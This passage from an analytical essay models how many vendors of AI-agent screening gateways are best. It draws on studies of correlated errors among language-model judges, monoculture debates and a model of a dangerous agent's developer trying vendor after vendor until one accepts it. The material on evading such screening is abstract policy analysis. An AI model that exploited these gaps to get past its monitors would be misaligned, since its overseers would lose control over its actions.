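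How often the same trick works on two models depends on the correlation between their errors, *ρ*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If every pair of vendors has the same correlation, the earlier formula still works when we replace *H* with *H* + *ρ*(1 − *H*) and let *p* be each vendor's total failure probability.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven developers. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, and all nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Kohli calculates that the nine carried as much information as 2.18 independent judges. That calculation uses the same formula in another form. Nine equal vendors have an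 *H* of 0.11, a correlation of 0.39 raises it to 0.46, and 1/0.46 is about 2.18. On the scale competition authorities use, this correlation makes an index of 1,100 equivalent to one of 4,600.

Better models may not help with this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance.

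Pairwise correlations can also understate the worst case. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 per cent. A calculation fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted a little over 2 per cent. The excess looks like *q*, a common cause that makes every model fail at once. But 17 problems is a small number, and a few may be errors in the answer key, which would produce the same pattern.

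*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) weakens the argument for using several models as a safeguard. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4 per cent of the time, but the majority vote did not always select it. A gateway that screens requests with one carefully chosen model may therefore do better than one that uses a majority vote of several.

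A gateway may also use one model to check another's work. The chance that both make the same mistake is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their separate error rates. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, applied this to 15 models judging true and false claims. Their main method read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a second way of reading the models, it rose slightly. The accuracy of the checker mattered at least as much as who made it.

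All of these experiments measured wrong answers to test questions. They are relevant to an agent that misjudges a request, but they don't measure how often two vendors' servers fail on the same day.

### Harm when nothing fails

Sharing can also make ordinary decisions worse. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) considers two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If they rank separately, the second firm uses its own ranking, which can correct a mistake in the first. Under certain conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither used it.

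Later work suggests that this loss is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss and concludes that monoculture is "not that bad". In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that the case for many algorithms usually makes the implausible assumption that their errors are independent. In their simulations, a single algorithm that averaged many independent estimates chose slightly better candidates than separate algorithms did. But building such an algorithm may be expensive, and averaging models that share mistakes would help much less.

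The effect arises when firms compete for the same people, so it could apply to agents that screen job applicants or borrowers. It hardly applies to a gateway that checks whether an agent may change an invoice, because one company getting the correct answer doesn't leave another worse off.

### Whether a large vendor is safer

So far *p* has not depended on a vendor's size, but the long argument over Microsoft Windows was partly about whether it does. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that the dominance of Windows, with 94 per cent of American sales of consumer client software, let one attack spread to nearly every computer. They wrote that spare machines of the same kind protect against random faults, but only different kinds of machine protect against an attack that spreads from one to the next.

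Popularity may also raise *p*. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, described a "monoculture penalty," in which common products attract more attackers and infections spread through them faster. If a single gateway vendor drew three times as many attacks as each of ten smaller ones, it would have to be about 21 times better at resisting each attack, rather than seven times better.

The opposing case is that one system is easier to look after. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Aucsmith compared computers to an airline's fleet. Airlines standardise to save on purchasing and maintenance, rather than buying many types of aircraft in case a design fault grounds one of them. Bruce Schneier, who had co-written the report on Windows, partly agreed in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010). He thought one operating system locked down by experts was far more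 secure than two run by less expert staff.

A workshop for the US Air Force, reported in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), separated attacks that exploit a bad configuration from those that exploit a flaw in the software. Uniform systems are better against the first kind, because experts can get one configuration right, but worse against the second. The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead with standard desktop computers but to randomise details such as how each copy of the software arranges its memory, so that an attack written for one copy would often only crash another. For agents, excessive permissions are a configuration problem, and a bug in the gateway is a software flaw. A shared vendor will therefore reduce risk most where customers' own configuration mistakes are the main danger.

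Schneier also objected that computers running the same product do not all fail together. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same software had different protections and updates. If a failure reaches only a fraction *f* of a vendor's customers, expected harm is multiplied by *f*². A single vendor therefore causes less expected harm than ten vendors with the same 5 per cent failure rate if its failures reach less than 38 per cent of its customers and theirs reach all of theirs. Staged releases can keep an update that causes crashes below that threshold, but they help little against a stolen master key or the silent loss of accuracy that Shelby describes.

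### Refusing a dangerous agent

Suppose the developer of a dangerous agent can try one vendor after another until somebody accepts it. The agent is blocked only if every vendor refuses. If each of *n* vendors refuses independently with probability *r*, they all refuse with probability *r*ⁿ. When *r* is 0.9, two vendors both refuse 81 per cent of the time, while ten vendors all refuse 35 per cent of the time. For ten vendors to block the agent as often as two do, each would have to refuse about 98 per cent of the time.

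Some agents never pass through a vendor, such as those that run on an employee's laptop. If *c* is the share of dangerous agents that do pass through one, the share blocked is *cr*ⁿ. With *c* at 60 per cent, ten vendors block 21 per cent and two block 49 per cent. But strict or expensive vendors may lead more agents to bypass them. If *c* fell from 60 to 26 per cent after the market shrank to two vendors, those two would block only 21 per cent, the same as the original ten.

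The number of vendors matters in this model only because the agent can try any of them. An attacker who wants one particular company's records has to get past that company's vendor, and the chance of refusal is 90 per cent regardless of how many other vendors exist.

Vendors may also be lax on purpose, because refusing agents loses sales. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyses this kind of incentive. In what Varian calls a weakest-link system, security depends on whoever makes the least effort. If the cost of effort varies between participants, adding more of them makes the system less reliable, because the group is more likely to include someone for whom care is very expensive. If all participants are identical, their number makes no difference. Varian's remedy is a minimum standard of care, with anyone who falls below it paying for the resulting losses.

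Detecting a dangerous agent is different because one vendor's discovery is enough, provided that vendors warn each other. If each vendor has a 30 per cent chance of noticing the agent, the chance that at least one notices it is 97 per cent with ten vendors and 51 per cent with two. Varian calls this a best-shot system and finds that one participant tends to do all the work while the others free ride, so the advantage of having ten vendors is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

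### Adding the two effects

Let *D* be the yearly harm that dangerous agents would do if nobody blocked them, and *L* the harm if every customer's vendor failed at once. We keep *p* at 5 per cent, *r* at 0.9 and *c* at 60 per cent, and assume no shared component.

| Change in the market | Extra harm from failures | Harm avoided by blocking | Worthwhile if *D* is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten vendors to two | 0.019*L* | 0.277*D* | 7% of *L* |
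| Two vendors to one | 0.024*L* | 0.054*D* | 44% of *L* |

Most of the gain in enforcement comes before the market reaches a monopoly. The last merger adds more failure risk than all the earlier ones combined, but prevents only a fifth as much harm from dangerous agents. The safety case for a few strong vendors is therefore much easier to make than the case for one, unless that one is also far more reliable.

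The table also depends on vendors deciding separately. If the ten agreed to refuse agents on a common list that caught 90 per cent of dangerous ones, they would block as many as a monopoly. The list would be a shared component, since a bad entry could stop legitimate agents everywhere. With a 1 per cent chance of such a failure, expected harm from failures would be 0.0172*L*, below the 0.0263*L* of two separate vendors. The ten would lose that advantage if the chance of failure exceeded about 1.9 per cent. They would also block fewer dangerous agents if even one vendor quietly ignored the list to win customers.
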